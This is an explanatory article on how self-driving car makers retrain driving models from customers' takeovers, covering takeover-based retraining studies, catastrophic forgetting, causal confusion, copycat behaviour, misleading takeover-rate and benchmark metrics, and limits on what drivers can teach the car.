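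These driving results all come from a simulator, which the software could use to predict the car's path. A real car would need another way to predict its path. Cai and colleagues tried a simple predictor that calculates the car's motion and treats all other traffic as stationary, and the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. In this comparison, a trained network replaced the human supervisor. They have not yet tried the method on a physical vehicle.

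They also assume that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately. Porsche's simulator test showed that ordinary drivers do not, because their corrections were inconsistent. One careful supervisor can avoid much of this inconsistency, but a carmaker that trains on its customers' takeovers has to deal with it from every driver in the fleet.

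## How do corrections from many drivers reach every car?

Customers who supervise their cars take over the driving every day, whereas Cai and colleagues had to stage such takeovers in a simulator. *Fleet learning* is the cycle that turns customers' takeovers into a new version of the shared model or map. A car saves a recording around each takeover and uploads it. The maker discards unusable recordings and sorts the rest. Engineers then retrain the model on the company's computers, test it, and release it as an over-the-air update. The model in the car stays the same until that update.

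The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that researchers still mostly use feedback such as driver corrections as a fixed dataset for one round of retraining.

### What the car saves

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) traced how driver takeovers on the road lead to a retrained model. They used recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One of the paper's two contact addresses is at the carmaker Changan. They cite Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, Nature Communications, 2026) for the idea of improving a model with feedback from its own drives.

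The cars run an end-to-end model with about 140 million parameters, which takes in seven camera views and lidar. Ten times a second, the model plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and gives each a confidence score, and the car follows the start of the highest-scoring one. When the driver or a safety tester takes over, the car saves the sensor data, the model's plans and the person's actions from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. In one recording, a street cleaner steps into the car's path and the car leaves too little room.

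Ren and colleagues discarded recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's track. This left 11,162 recordings, about 186 hours of driving, with just over four million usable frames. The filter does not screen out takeovers that were late or unnecessary.

### Sorting the reasons

Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers in the raw recordings, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. The rest involved braking, traffic lights and other problems. These categories describe what the car was doing, but not whether it was driving badly. More than half of the interventions by Porsche's commuters expressed a personal preference. A maker that retrains a shared model on such interventions applies individual drivers' preferences to every car.

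Tesla used to ask drivers why they had taken over, through a menu it has since removed. It added the "Navigation" choice in spring 2026, with version 14.3.2 of Full Self-Driving. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, drivers had previously reported missed turns and wrong entrances under "Other", which made them hard to separate from mistakes in the driving itself, such as a bad lane change or hesitation. Owners had complained of confusing routes, wrong speed limits and cars that kept heading for the back entrance of a building. Fakti.bg expects Tesla's networks to learn much faster from the sorted data, but cites no statement from Tesla about how it uses the answers. The answers were also not very reliable, because many owners pressed "Critical" every time.

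Even a driver who presses "Navigation" honestly may be reporting either of two faults. The car may have had the right route and failed to follow it, as in one of the Chinese recordings, where it missed a right turn, or it may have followed a bad route. Training the driving policy on the driver's path makes sense in the first case, but in the second it could teach the policy to ignore its route at similar-looking junctions.

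### Moving the correction earlier

For each moment in a recording, training needs a target path that the model should have planned. Direct imitation uses the path the car took over the next six seconds. Just before a takeover, this path starts with the software's mistake and ends with the driver's late correction, so a model that copies it learns to correct late too. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model learns to abandon a good plan.

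Ren and colleagues therefore had software create other paths to choose from. Some are the driver's own correction, moved earlier. Suppose that a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver takes over at second 10 and steers left. Seen from second 8, the recorded path runs straight for 20 m before it bears left. To move the correction forward by 1.5 seconds, the software takes the path driven from second 9.5 onwards and slides it back to where the car was at second 8. The new path bears left after 5 m. In symbols,

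new position after s seconds = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ),

where p is the recorded position, measured from the car's position at the moment in question, and Δ is the shift. The software makes five versions, with shifts from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

The shift makes the manoeuvre start earlier, both in time and along the road. This is fine for a swerve around a street cleaner, but a right turn that starts 15 m early crosses the kerb. In two of the four cases the paper illustrates, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The software also replaces a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30°.

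The other candidates come from the model's own 32 plans. The software makes three variants of each by stretching or shrinking it lengthwise and sideways by random factors, typically up to about 30%. A 60 m plan stretched lengthwise by 30% becomes 78 m long, which means driving faster. These variants, the original plans, the shifted corrections and the recorded path make 134 candidates for each moment.

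### Choosing a better target

A second network, the scorer, rates the candidates. During ordinary driving, its training raises the score of whichever candidate is closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this counts for only a tenth as much, and the training adds a penalty:

log(1 + exp(r − m)),

where r is the score of the recorded path and m is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If the recorded path scores 2 points above that average, the penalty is 2.13. If it scores 2 points below, the penalty is 0.13. Training thus pushes down the score of the path that led to a takeover, and nobody has to say which alternative would have been right.

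The software then replaces the target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 points higher than the recorded path. In a sample of the training data, it replaced 34.39% of the targets in that window. Everywhere else, the model still learns from what the car or the person did.

Finally, Ren and colleagues retrained the parts of the model that propose and choose paths, and left the rest unchanged. The scorer stays with the carmaker, so the car needs no extra computing power.

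In a test on ordinary driving without takeovers, the scorer chose paths that were on average 1.56 m from the ones the drivers took, compared with 5.00 m for random choices and 0.33 m for the closest candidates available. This shows that the scorer can recognise normal driving. Recognising the right path before a takeover is harder, and there is no correct answer to compare with in that case.

### The results in simulation

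The main test used 596 scenes that Ren and colleagues rebuilt from takeover recordings kept out of the training. The test was closed-loop, meaning the software's actions changed what it encountered next. The simulator redrew the camera images and lidar points to match wherever the model steered the car, but the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, mainly that the car hit no vehicle, obstacle or kerb.

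The table shows the percentage of successful runs in the 587 scenes that ran properly for every method. The scene counts are calculated from these percentages. "Optimised paths" is a rival method that adjusts the recorded paths according to fixed penalties and limits before training on them.

| Situation | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Optimised paths | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
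| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94 | 84.90 | 81.63 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40 | 78.95 | 84.21 | 82.46 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82 | 38.78 | 40.82 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72 | 74.07 | 70.90 | 77.25 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55 | 63.83 | 42.55 | 72.34 |
| All | 587 | 70.87 | 75.30 | 71.89 | 81.60 |

The full method improved on the deployed model in every row. In one scene where a pedestrian walks into the car's path, the deployed model brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hits the pedestrian, while the retrained model brakes earlier, reaches about 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stops.

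The deployed model got through 71% of scenes in which a person had taken over. Many of those takeovers were probably not needed to prevent a crash, although the rebuilt scenes may also be easier than the real ones. The listed checks don't cover whether the car took the right turning, so the test is a poor measure of navigation, which is the most common reason for takeovers.

The success rate depends heavily on the settings. With the shifted corrections but no stretched variants, it was 73.23%, below direct imitation. It was 78.62% with five variants of each plan instead of three, and 75.93% with three shifts instead of five. The published settings did best on the same scenes that produced the headline figure of 81.60%. If Ren and colleagues chose the settings for that reason, the headline figure is probably slightly too high.

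Replacing more targets lowered success by about two points. In that test, the software could replace the target at any point in the automated driving and for any improvement in score, and it replaced 77.87% of them. Treating the driver's recorded correction as the preferred path also lowered success, to 76.31%. Drivers' corrections contain useful information, since even imitating them directly raised the total, but they are not reliable enough to use as answers.

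### When the average hides harm

Direct imitation raised the overall success rate by more than four percentage points but made the car worse in two situations. It succeeded in 208 of the cut-in scenes, compared with 213 for the deployed model, and in 19 of the scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic, compared with 20. It gained 32 scenes in the other three situations, for a net gain of 26.

These losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. Even if the retrained model failed five cut-ins that the old one had passed and fixed none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 16. The results for optimised paths are a clearer warning. That method passed 13 fewer cut-ins than the deployed model, but its total still rose by a point because it passed 13 more scenes with oncoming traffic and six more at junctions. Four of the six retraining methods in the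 paper did worse on cut-ins than the model they started from.

A *regression* is something the old software did correctly and the new software does not. The totals for each situation can hide regressions too. If the new software handles five fewer cut-ins correctly than the old, there might be five regressions, or 15 regressions and 10 repairs. A maker needs to compare the old and new software scene by scene to find out.

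The total also depends on the mix of scenes. A driver who commutes on a motorway meets many vehicles cutting in and never turns left across traffic. For that driver, the model trained by direct imitation could well be worse than the one it replaced, despite its better total.

The fixed traffic makes cut-ins especially hard to judge. If the retrained car arrives a second earlier than the recorded one did, the other vehicle pulls across anyway, whereas a real driver might wait. The simulation can also overestimate how well the retrained car drives, because it leaves out drivers who would react badly to the new behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest sending models like theirs to customers over the air, but report no road test. All the scenes in their driving test come from takeovers, so the test can't show whether the retrained model became worse at ordinary driving.

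### Failures that no driver corrected

Takeover recordings contain only the problems that made someone intervene. A maker can find others by replaying ordinary drives. *World Engine* (2026) describes this process for Huawei's driving system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. Software gives the model recorded scenes and flags those where the model's planned path would hit something or leave the road. It rebuilds these in simulation and varies them, for example by having a neighbouring car cut in more sharply. The model then trains on these variations by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress.

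Huawei's base model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. In simulation, the extra practice reduced collisions by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenes. Across 10,986 common scenes, it reduced collisions with moving road users by 13.2% and with stationary objects by 20.0%. The tests ran on the same computing hardware that the cars use.

The researchers also drove about 200 km in Shanghai. The old model needed one safety-critical intervention and the retrained one needed none. This is very weak evidence of improvement, because a model that needs one intervention every 200 km on average still has a 37% chance of completing that distance without any.

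*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers by a program instead of a human. In the CARLA simulator, a rule-based driver with perfect information monitors the model and takes over for 2.5 seconds when, for instance, it predicts a collision within one second. The program corrects consistently, so the experiment avoids the problem of inconsistent human corrections, which Ren and colleagues set out to solve.

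Gao and colleagues' model writes a short instruction before it plans a path. Nobody knows the correct path for the second before a takeover, so they trained the model on better instructions instead, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". This raised the average time to collision, a measure of how much margin the car keeps, from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. After three rounds of the full procedure, the share of test routes completed on time and without a violation rose from 64.84% to 73.73%.

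### How new lessons damage old skills

Different skills in a network can depend on the same numbers, so a correction to one skill can change another. Suppose one number controls how strongly the car brakes for anything close to the edge of its lane. Drivers keep pressing the accelerator because the car slows too much for parked lorries, and retraining on those recordings reduces the number from 1.0 to 0.6. The car now also brakes less for vehicles that are about to cut in, although no recording showed one. Real networks have millions of such numbers, and it is hard to tell in advance which skills share them.

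*Continual Learning Strategy in One-Stage Object Detection Framework Based on Experience Replay* explains that a network trained only on new material overwrites what it learned before. Engineers call severe cases of this *catastrophic forgetting*. More data is therefore not always better. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* calls this a safety concern and proposes a method meant to guarantee that further training never makes a car worse.

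The most common protection is to mix old recordings with the new ones. In the parked-lorry example, old recordings of cut-ins would raise the number again, or make the network find another way to tell a lorry from a merging car. Gao and colleagues tried different mixtures, and their model drove best when 20% of the training examples came from takeovers and 80% from the original data. Its score fell as the share of takeovers rose further, and was lowest when it trained only on takeovers.

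Freezing most of the network, as Ren and colleagues did, protects the parts that detect vehicles and lanes, but the parts that plan can still lose what they learned earlier.

*World Engine* combines old recordings with a penalty for drifting away from the old model. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two models give to each action. In one common form, it is

Σ new × log(new / old),

with the sum taken over all the possible actions. If the old model would brake with a probability of 0.9 and the new one with 0.8, the penalty is 0.04. If the new one would brake only half the time, it is 0.51. The new model can still change a lot where the reward for doing so is large, but small rewards will not pay for big changes.

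The same researchers tested several kinds of retraining on nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings. The first score in the table rates the model's plans in common scenes. The other two come from rare, dangerous scenes in which the model controlled a simulated car. Higher is better for all three.

| Material for retraining | Plans in common scenes | Success in rare scenes (%) | Progress in rare scenes |
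|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 73.66 | 46.71 |
| Common recordings | 87.69 | 69.63 | 51.02 |
| Rare recordings | 88.51 | 73.35 | 51.86 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 87.20 | 32.49 |
| Full method | 88.95 | 88.89 | 47.66 |

Retraining on common recordings improved the model's driving in common scenes but worsened it in rare, dangerous ones. After retraining with synthetic replays, the model succeeded far more often in the dangerous scenes, but it made much less progress in them and planned worse in common scenes. A carmaker that checked only the success rate in dangerous scenes would have judged this version nearly as good as the best one.

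A carmaker has to repeat the cycle for as long as it supports the cars, and the evidence conflicts on whether a model keeps improving over repeated rounds. *World Engine* found that several rounds tended to destabilise its small model of 58.3 million parameters, probably because the model lacked the capacity to absorb the corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. The model that Gao and colleagues used improved in each of its three rounds. It includes a language model with about half a billion parameters, which would fit that explanation, but the two training methods also differ in many other ways.

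### Fixing one junction

Suppose drivers keep taking over at a junction where the left lane becomes a turning lane, because the car stays in that lane even though its route goes straight on. The maker could edit the shared map, write a rule or retrain the model.

A map edit marks a lane as turn-only, so every car with the new data gets into the correct lane in time. The edit is quick to make and easy to undo, and it doesn't change how the car behaves at other junctions. Musk's 2016 list of exceptions for particular places worked this way.

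A rule could make the car leave any turn-only lane 200 m before a junction unless its route turns there. This would cover every junction where the car recognises such a lane, but it may conflict with another rule, such as one against changing lanes beside a bus. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) warn in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* that fixing individual cases by hand is laborious and may contradict other driving functions. In a car with an end-to-end model, the rule also has to sit outside the network and override its plans.

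The maker adds the recordings from the junction to the training data and retrains the model. This could help at similar junctions elsewhere, but the maker cannot be sure it will fix this one.

Having many recordings from one place can even cause problems. Autonomous buses drive the same routes every day, and their disengagements often cluster at a few difficult spots. *DTCCL* (2025) warns that plain imitation easily overfits to these few cases, so the network learns their details instead of the general lesson. At our junction, it might learn to change lanes when it sees the petrol station on the corner. In *DTCCL*, each disengagement therefore triggers the creation of additional training data on a server.

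Whether the maker should correct the map or retrain the network depends on why the car went wrong. If the map was out of date, the maker should correct it, since retraining would make the network rely less on accurate maps too. If the car misreads turning lanes in many towns, editing junctions one at a time will never fix them all, and retraining is worth the risk. A maker may reasonably edit the map at once and retrain later. It should then test the new model without the edit, which would otherwise hide whether the model has learned to handle the junction.

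## Why can learned behaviour differ from what was intended?

A maker can retrain a driving policy on accurate recordings, see its test scores improve, and still get behaviour that nobody wanted. The drivers in the recordings may have driven badly, or the network may have linked their good driving to the wrong cause. The maker may also have measured the wrong thing, applied a good lesson too widely, or never decided whose wishes the car should follow.

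### Copying drivers' bad habits

Imitation learning adjusts a network to match what drivers did, whether or not they should have done it. Suppose the limit on a street is 50 km/h and four recordings show cars doing 48, 50, 54 and 60. A network trained to minimise squared error would learn the average, 53 km/h, and break the limit on every trip, although half the drivers kept to it. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, saw a similar averaging effect when they trained a planner on one person's driving. The planner reproduced the driver's main pattern but lost the quicker variations.

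Customers' recordings are likely to contain plenty of speeding, as Porsche's road study showed. A carmaker could discard every recording of a speeding car, but on a road where most people speed, this would leave mainly recordings made in heavy traffic. The network might then drive on an empty road as it would in heavy traffic.

Training on more drivers does not necessarily provide better examples. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) reports fewer collisions after adding the recorded paths of nearby vehicles to the training data. The researchers filtered these vehicles by distance, visibility and position on the road, and favoured those that turned a lot, but none of these filters removes speeding vehicles.

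A car can learn the wrong behaviour from a good driver if the driver knew something the car cannot sense. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in the CARLA simulator, where a neural network usually learns by copying a program that has perfect information. The program brakes for pedestrians hidden behind other objects, so the network gets examples of braking with no visible cause. The program also takes narrow gaps safely because it knows every vehicle's exact speed, which the network can only estimate. Restricting the program to what the network's sensors could detect, along with clearer route instructions, produced better driving. A carmaker cannot restrict what its customers perceive, so when a driver brakes after hearing a siren, a car without microphones records the braking but not the reason for it.

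The simplest remedy for speeding is to limit the speed after the network has made its plan. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe a network from the driverless-car company Waymo that gives a probability for each place the car could be a moment later. They suggest that software could exclude the places the car could reach only by speeding, but they did not test this. The software would also need to know the correct limit, which Porsche's cruise control sometimes got wrong.

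### Learning the wrong reason

Suppose a camera inside the car films both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The recordings contain 100 braking manoeuvres of five seconds each, with ten images per second. The light is already on in 4,900 of these 5,000 images. A network that brakes only when the light is on therefore gets 98% of the braking images right without detecting any pedestrians. When this network drives the car by itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

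The dashboard light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means that the network relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. The light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, so the mistake cannot be detected from them. One occurs without the other only when the network controls the car.

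Extra information can make a network drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two otherwise identical networks learned from the same kind of recordings, and the one that also received the car's past positions drove worse.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
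| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with past positions predicted the human driver better but needed more than twice as many interventions. Collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio means little. But an engineer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the network that drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues also propose a remedy. They train one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations, so the software runs the network with only a few of them and records how well each one does. It then estimates how much each input contributes to success and switches off the ones that do not help. They tested this on the video game Pong, with the previous move shown as a small number on the screen. The method correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

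The method was tested only on games and simple control tasks. Applying it to driving would mean letting a car drive with some of its inputs switched off, including information about pedestrians, and this is acceptable only in simulation.

### The car that does not start again

If a driver waits at a red light for a minute and the car records ten images a second, the right action in 599 of the 600 images is to stay still. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that networks trained to imitate drivers learn to associate low speed with not accelerating. The networks then stop too often and have trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

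It is a special case of what *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the copycat problem, in which a network repeats the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when it occurs. Let ε be the share of images in which the driver's action changes in a way the earlier actions do not predict. If each such image costs the copycat an error of 1, its average error is ε. Training prefers the copycat whenever

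average error of the best driver > ε.

At the traffic light, ε is 1/600, or about 0.0017. A network that recognises traffic lights can still have an average error of 0.005 because its pedal pressure never quite matches the human's. By this measure, it looks three times worse than a network that ignores traffic lights.

A network that has learned to copy the driver's previous action also does well on recordings kept out of its training, so testing it on them does not reveal the copying. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that the problem is not overfitting.

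More data can also make the problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. They counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still without accelerating for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. All the data came from one small town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours added little variety. A carmaker's fleet would add far more variety, but its data would also include many hours of waiting at lights.

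Codevilla and colleagues addressed this problem by making the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as plan its actions. This makes it rely more on visible causes of speed, such as traffic lights and free space. Some cars still failed to restart, but in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

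Wen and colleagues instead start by training a small network that receives only the driver's past actions. Where this network predicts the next action badly, something outside the car has probably changed, so they give the images from those moments more weight when training the driving network. The table shows the percentage of successful trips in dense simulated traffic.

| Training | Car's speed provided | Speed withheld |
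|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Latest image and six earlier ones | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, with more weight on key moments | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| DAgger, with 120,000 extra expert actions | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the network received the car's speed, the extra weight only brought its performance back to that of a network with no memory. The earlier images helped when speed was missing because a network can estimate speed by comparing images.

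If training gives the key moments too much weight, the car can fail to stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method could amplify errors in the data, although they had not seen this happen. Customers' takeovers could include such errors. For example, an accidental press of the brake is a sudden change that past actions do not predict, so the method would give it extra weight.

A simpler remedy is to remove the car's past positions from some of the training examples. Bansal and colleagues at Waymo did this in half of their examples because they were concerned that their network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down. They then ran the trained network through 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and it behaved correctly in all of them. When Wen and colleagues tested a similar remedy, it raised success only from 33% to 34%.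 The results may differ because Waymo's network received a drawn map with the stop signs marked, while Wen and colleagues' network had to find the cause of each action in camera images.

### Do recent models react to pedestrians?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six published driving models by editing real camera images. They removed a pedestrian from each image and compared each model's plans with and without the pedestrian. They also darkened the original image to look like night, which should not change the plan. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones.

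The images came from 246 scenes in Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The car was standing still in most of them, so Yang and colleagues also gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the person would be, and a good driver would have slowed down or steered away. A model counted as avoiding the pedestrian if its plan moved by at least half a metre on average and was at least half a metre farther from the person. The models did this in 15 cases (1.9%). Darkening the image moved every model's plan further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did.

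One model, SimLingo, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. It had trained only in simulation, which may explain part of this.

These alarming results come from an open-loop test, in which each model plans from a single moment and never drives. The plans cover only 2.5 seconds, and a car that plans again several times a second might react in a later plan. The false speeds may also have confused models that receive several past images. Still, for another set of images, Yang and colleagues calculated how much the pedestrian's presence improved the plan's safety, on a scale from −1 to 1. The best model scored 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the human drivers' recorded paths.

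Some newer models write a description of the scene and a reason for their action before they plan a path, but this text can have little effect on the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) changed the meaning of the written reasoning in four such models and found that this changed the path much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The models it tested planned almost identical paths whenever they had camera images or the car's recent motion. An engineer who investigates a takeover should therefore not assume that the written reason caused the car's action.

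Researchers have proposed further remedies. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes the scene separately from the car's own motion, so the planner cannot just extrapolate from the car's speed. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the network towards the real causes by using records of where people look. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) relies less on the recorded path and more on what the car perceives. It reports the best results at the time on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult simulated routes, but with a success rate of only 48.64%. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes the problem as an open challenge.

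### When fewer takeovers mean less safety

Makers and owners like to measure progress by how often the driver takes over. This rate falls when the car drives better, but it also falls when drivers pay less attention or the car's mistakes become harder to notice.

In this invented example, a carmaker releases an update that fixes many annoying habits, such as hesitating at junctions and parking in the wrong place, but also makes the car pass cyclists slightly too closely. The figures are per 1,000 km.

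| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless annoyances that drivers correct | 40 | 12 |
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 13 |
| Dangerous errors that drivers correct | 9 | 8 |
| Total takeovers | 49 | 20 |
| Dangerous errors that nobody corrects | 1 | 5 |

Drivers had to take over about every 20 km with the old software and have to every 50 km with the new one, a 59% drop in takeovers. But dangerous errors rise by 30%, and those that drivers don't correct increase fivefold. Drivers come to trust the new software and look away more, and passing a cyclist too closely alarms them less than swerving towards an exit. If Musk is right that parking is the most common reason for taking over, better parking alone could greatly reduce Tesla's takeover rate without making its cars any safer on the road.

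The missed errors also affect the next round of training. Expert Intervention Learning and the scorer from Ren and colleagues both treat uncorrected driving as something to imitate. In the example, five close passes per 1,000 km would enter the training data as good driving, and the next version might make more of them.

Wayve's experiment had a similar weakness, because its reward was the car's speed until the safety driver took over. Suppose the car normally earns 1 per step, so that the future after the next step is worth 9 in Wayve's formula. Cutting a corner earns 1.2 for that step, but the driver takes over with probability p and the future value is lost. Cutting the corner pays if

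1.2 + (1 − p) × 9 > 1 + 9,

which is true whenever p is below about 2.2%. A driver who overlooks all but one in 50 cut corners is thus teaching the car to cut them.

The best remedy is to count errors whether or not anyone corrected them. Software can search ordinary drives for near misses, and people can review a random sample of drives to find what the software overlooked. Huawei's software, for example, searches for planned paths that would hit something. Reviewers would need roughly 10,000 km of driving from each version to tell 10 errors per 1,000 km from 13 with reasonable confidence.

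### High scores without looking at the road

Researchers' test scores can mislead in the same way. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing a model's view of the road hardly changed its scores on an older test. That test uses the nuScenes recordings to measure how closely a planned path matches the human driver's. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a second ago, so the car's speed and route command can predict most of the driver's path.

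NAVSIM, a newer test, was meant to be harder to cheat. It gives the planner real sensor data from one moment, then scores its planned path for the next four seconds on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images used by DrivoR, a leading planner, with memories of up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same place, so the new version could not detect any current traffic.

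| Planner | What it received besides its own motion and route command | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Current camera images | 93.7 |
| DrivoR with memory | Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| DrivoR without cameras | Nothing | 72.9 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

The planner with memory lost points mostly for slow progress. It drove more cautiously, especially in places that are often busy. In many of the scenes where it correctly stopped at a red light, the car was already braking at the start, so continuing to brake was enough.

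The result shows how much a familiar road layout can help a planner. It does not mean that a car could drive this way, because the other traffic in NAVSIM follows its recorded movements and four seconds is too short for many mistakes to matter. The same planner's scores fell much further on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where its actions affect what happens next.

Bansal and colleagues had already found something similar at Waymo. The version of their network that copied drivers most closely made smaller errors on recordings than their final version, but drove far worse in simulation. Closed-loop tests are therefore the best available remedy, although they depend on realistic traffic.

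### The right correction in the wrong place

A driver may press the accelerator in one bend because they know it opens out into a wide, empty road. If the maker retrains a shared model on this correction, the car may also speed up in bends that look similar but end at a farm gate. The training data doesn't include the driver's reason, so the model may learn to respond to the wrong features of the place.

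The final Waymo network may be an example. It had learned to steer around parked cars more reliably than any earlier version. But in two of 20 simulated scenes with a slow car ahead, it tried to steer around that car too, and grazed the left edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues do not say that learning to avoid parked cars caused this error. The final network was trained to ignore the driver in a random half of the examples. Another version, which instead copied the driver at half strength in every example, handled the slow car better but hit the parked car about half the time.

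A network can also fail because a new place looks different from where it was trained. In the 2019 test, the original command-following network by Codevilla, Müller and colleagues completed 79% of trips in the empty training town, but only 24% in an unfamiliar town with new weather. Yang and colleagues found that a model's ranking on standard tests predicted little about how it behaved near pedestrians at another site. However, Löwens and colleagues compared models inside and outside their training areas and found no evidence that the models had simply memorised locations.

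Storing a correction with its location, as the Porsche prototype does, prevents the car from applying it to other bends. But the same bend may need a different speed in rain or behind a school bus. The car should therefore also store the conditions in which the driver made the correction, and return to its ordinary behaviour when those conditions no longer hold. This slows learning, because the driver has to correct the car separately in dry weather, rain and darkness.

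If cars share a model, the maker can test whether it applies a learned behaviour in situations where it shouldn't. For example, after training the model to speed up in open bends, engineers would check how it drives in closed bends that no driver has corrected. Yang and colleagues' edited images use the same principle, since removing a pedestrian who is far from the car's path should not change the car's plan. These tests can find only the wrong generalisations that engineers think to look for.

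### When driver, maker and law disagree

Suppose the speed limit is 70 km/h and a driver of the Porsche prototype presses the accelerator to reach 90 on every trip. After three trips, the averaging rule has raised the learned speed to 87.5 km/h, which the driver never chose and nobody at Porsche approved. Averaging reduces the driver's corrections, but as a side effect it puts the driver's preference ahead of the law.

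A maker can prevent this by deciding beforehand what the driver may teach the car. The maker can let the driver teach the car a favourite parking space without restriction. It can set a minimum distance to the car ahead, so the driver can teach the car to leave more room but not dangerously little. It can also prevent corrections from changing how the car responds to speed limits, red lights and right of way. In the example, the software would store 70 km/h however often the driver pressed the pedal.

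The driver would then have to press the accelerator every day, which the learning was meant to avoid. A maker that allows 5 km/h over the limit would please more drivers, but the maker itself would have decided to break the law. Regulators could at least see that decision. Displaying "I have learned to drive faster here" would also help, but the driver's consent does not make the speed legal.

Limits of this kind protect only against behaviour that somebody can define in advance, such as leaving too small a gap. Intimidating cyclists is harder to define. The limits also depend on the accuracy of the car's perception and maps. If the car has stored a speed limit of 30 km/h for a road where the limit is now 70, a driver's corrections cannot teach it to drive faster.

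### Adding mistakes to the training data

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a network on about 26 million examples of expert driving, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. When the network only copied the experts, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. The experts never crashed or left the road, so the recordings contained no examples of what to avoid, and the car's small errors compounded. Adding synthetic errors to the training data improved its driving.

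They therefore altered some of the recorded paths by shifting a point in the middle by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60°, and drawing a smooth curve back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road. The training penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and another vehicle or the area outside the road. It also penalised straying from the line of the target path, whatever the car's speed. In a random half of the examples, it dropped the requirement to copy the driver and applied only these penalties.

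The tests used 20 simulated scenes of each kind. The network trained by plain copying never recovered when the car started off-centre or at an angle on the way into a bend. It recovered in half of those scenes when only altered paths were added to its training, and the final version recovered in all of them. The final version hit the parked car in 10% of the parked-car scenes, though some of these may have been impossible to pass safely at the starting speed. Waymo also used it to drive a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights, but Bansal and colleagues report no error rate for those drives.

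Synthetic errors teach the car to recover from situations that engineers know how to create. Engineers can easily shift a car half a metre, but they have more difficulty inventing a realistic reaction from another driver. The network still had trouble merging at T-junctions, partly because its input covered only 64 m of road ahead, and it was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations. No penalty applies to breaking the speed limit, so the penalties do not correct a habit of speeding.

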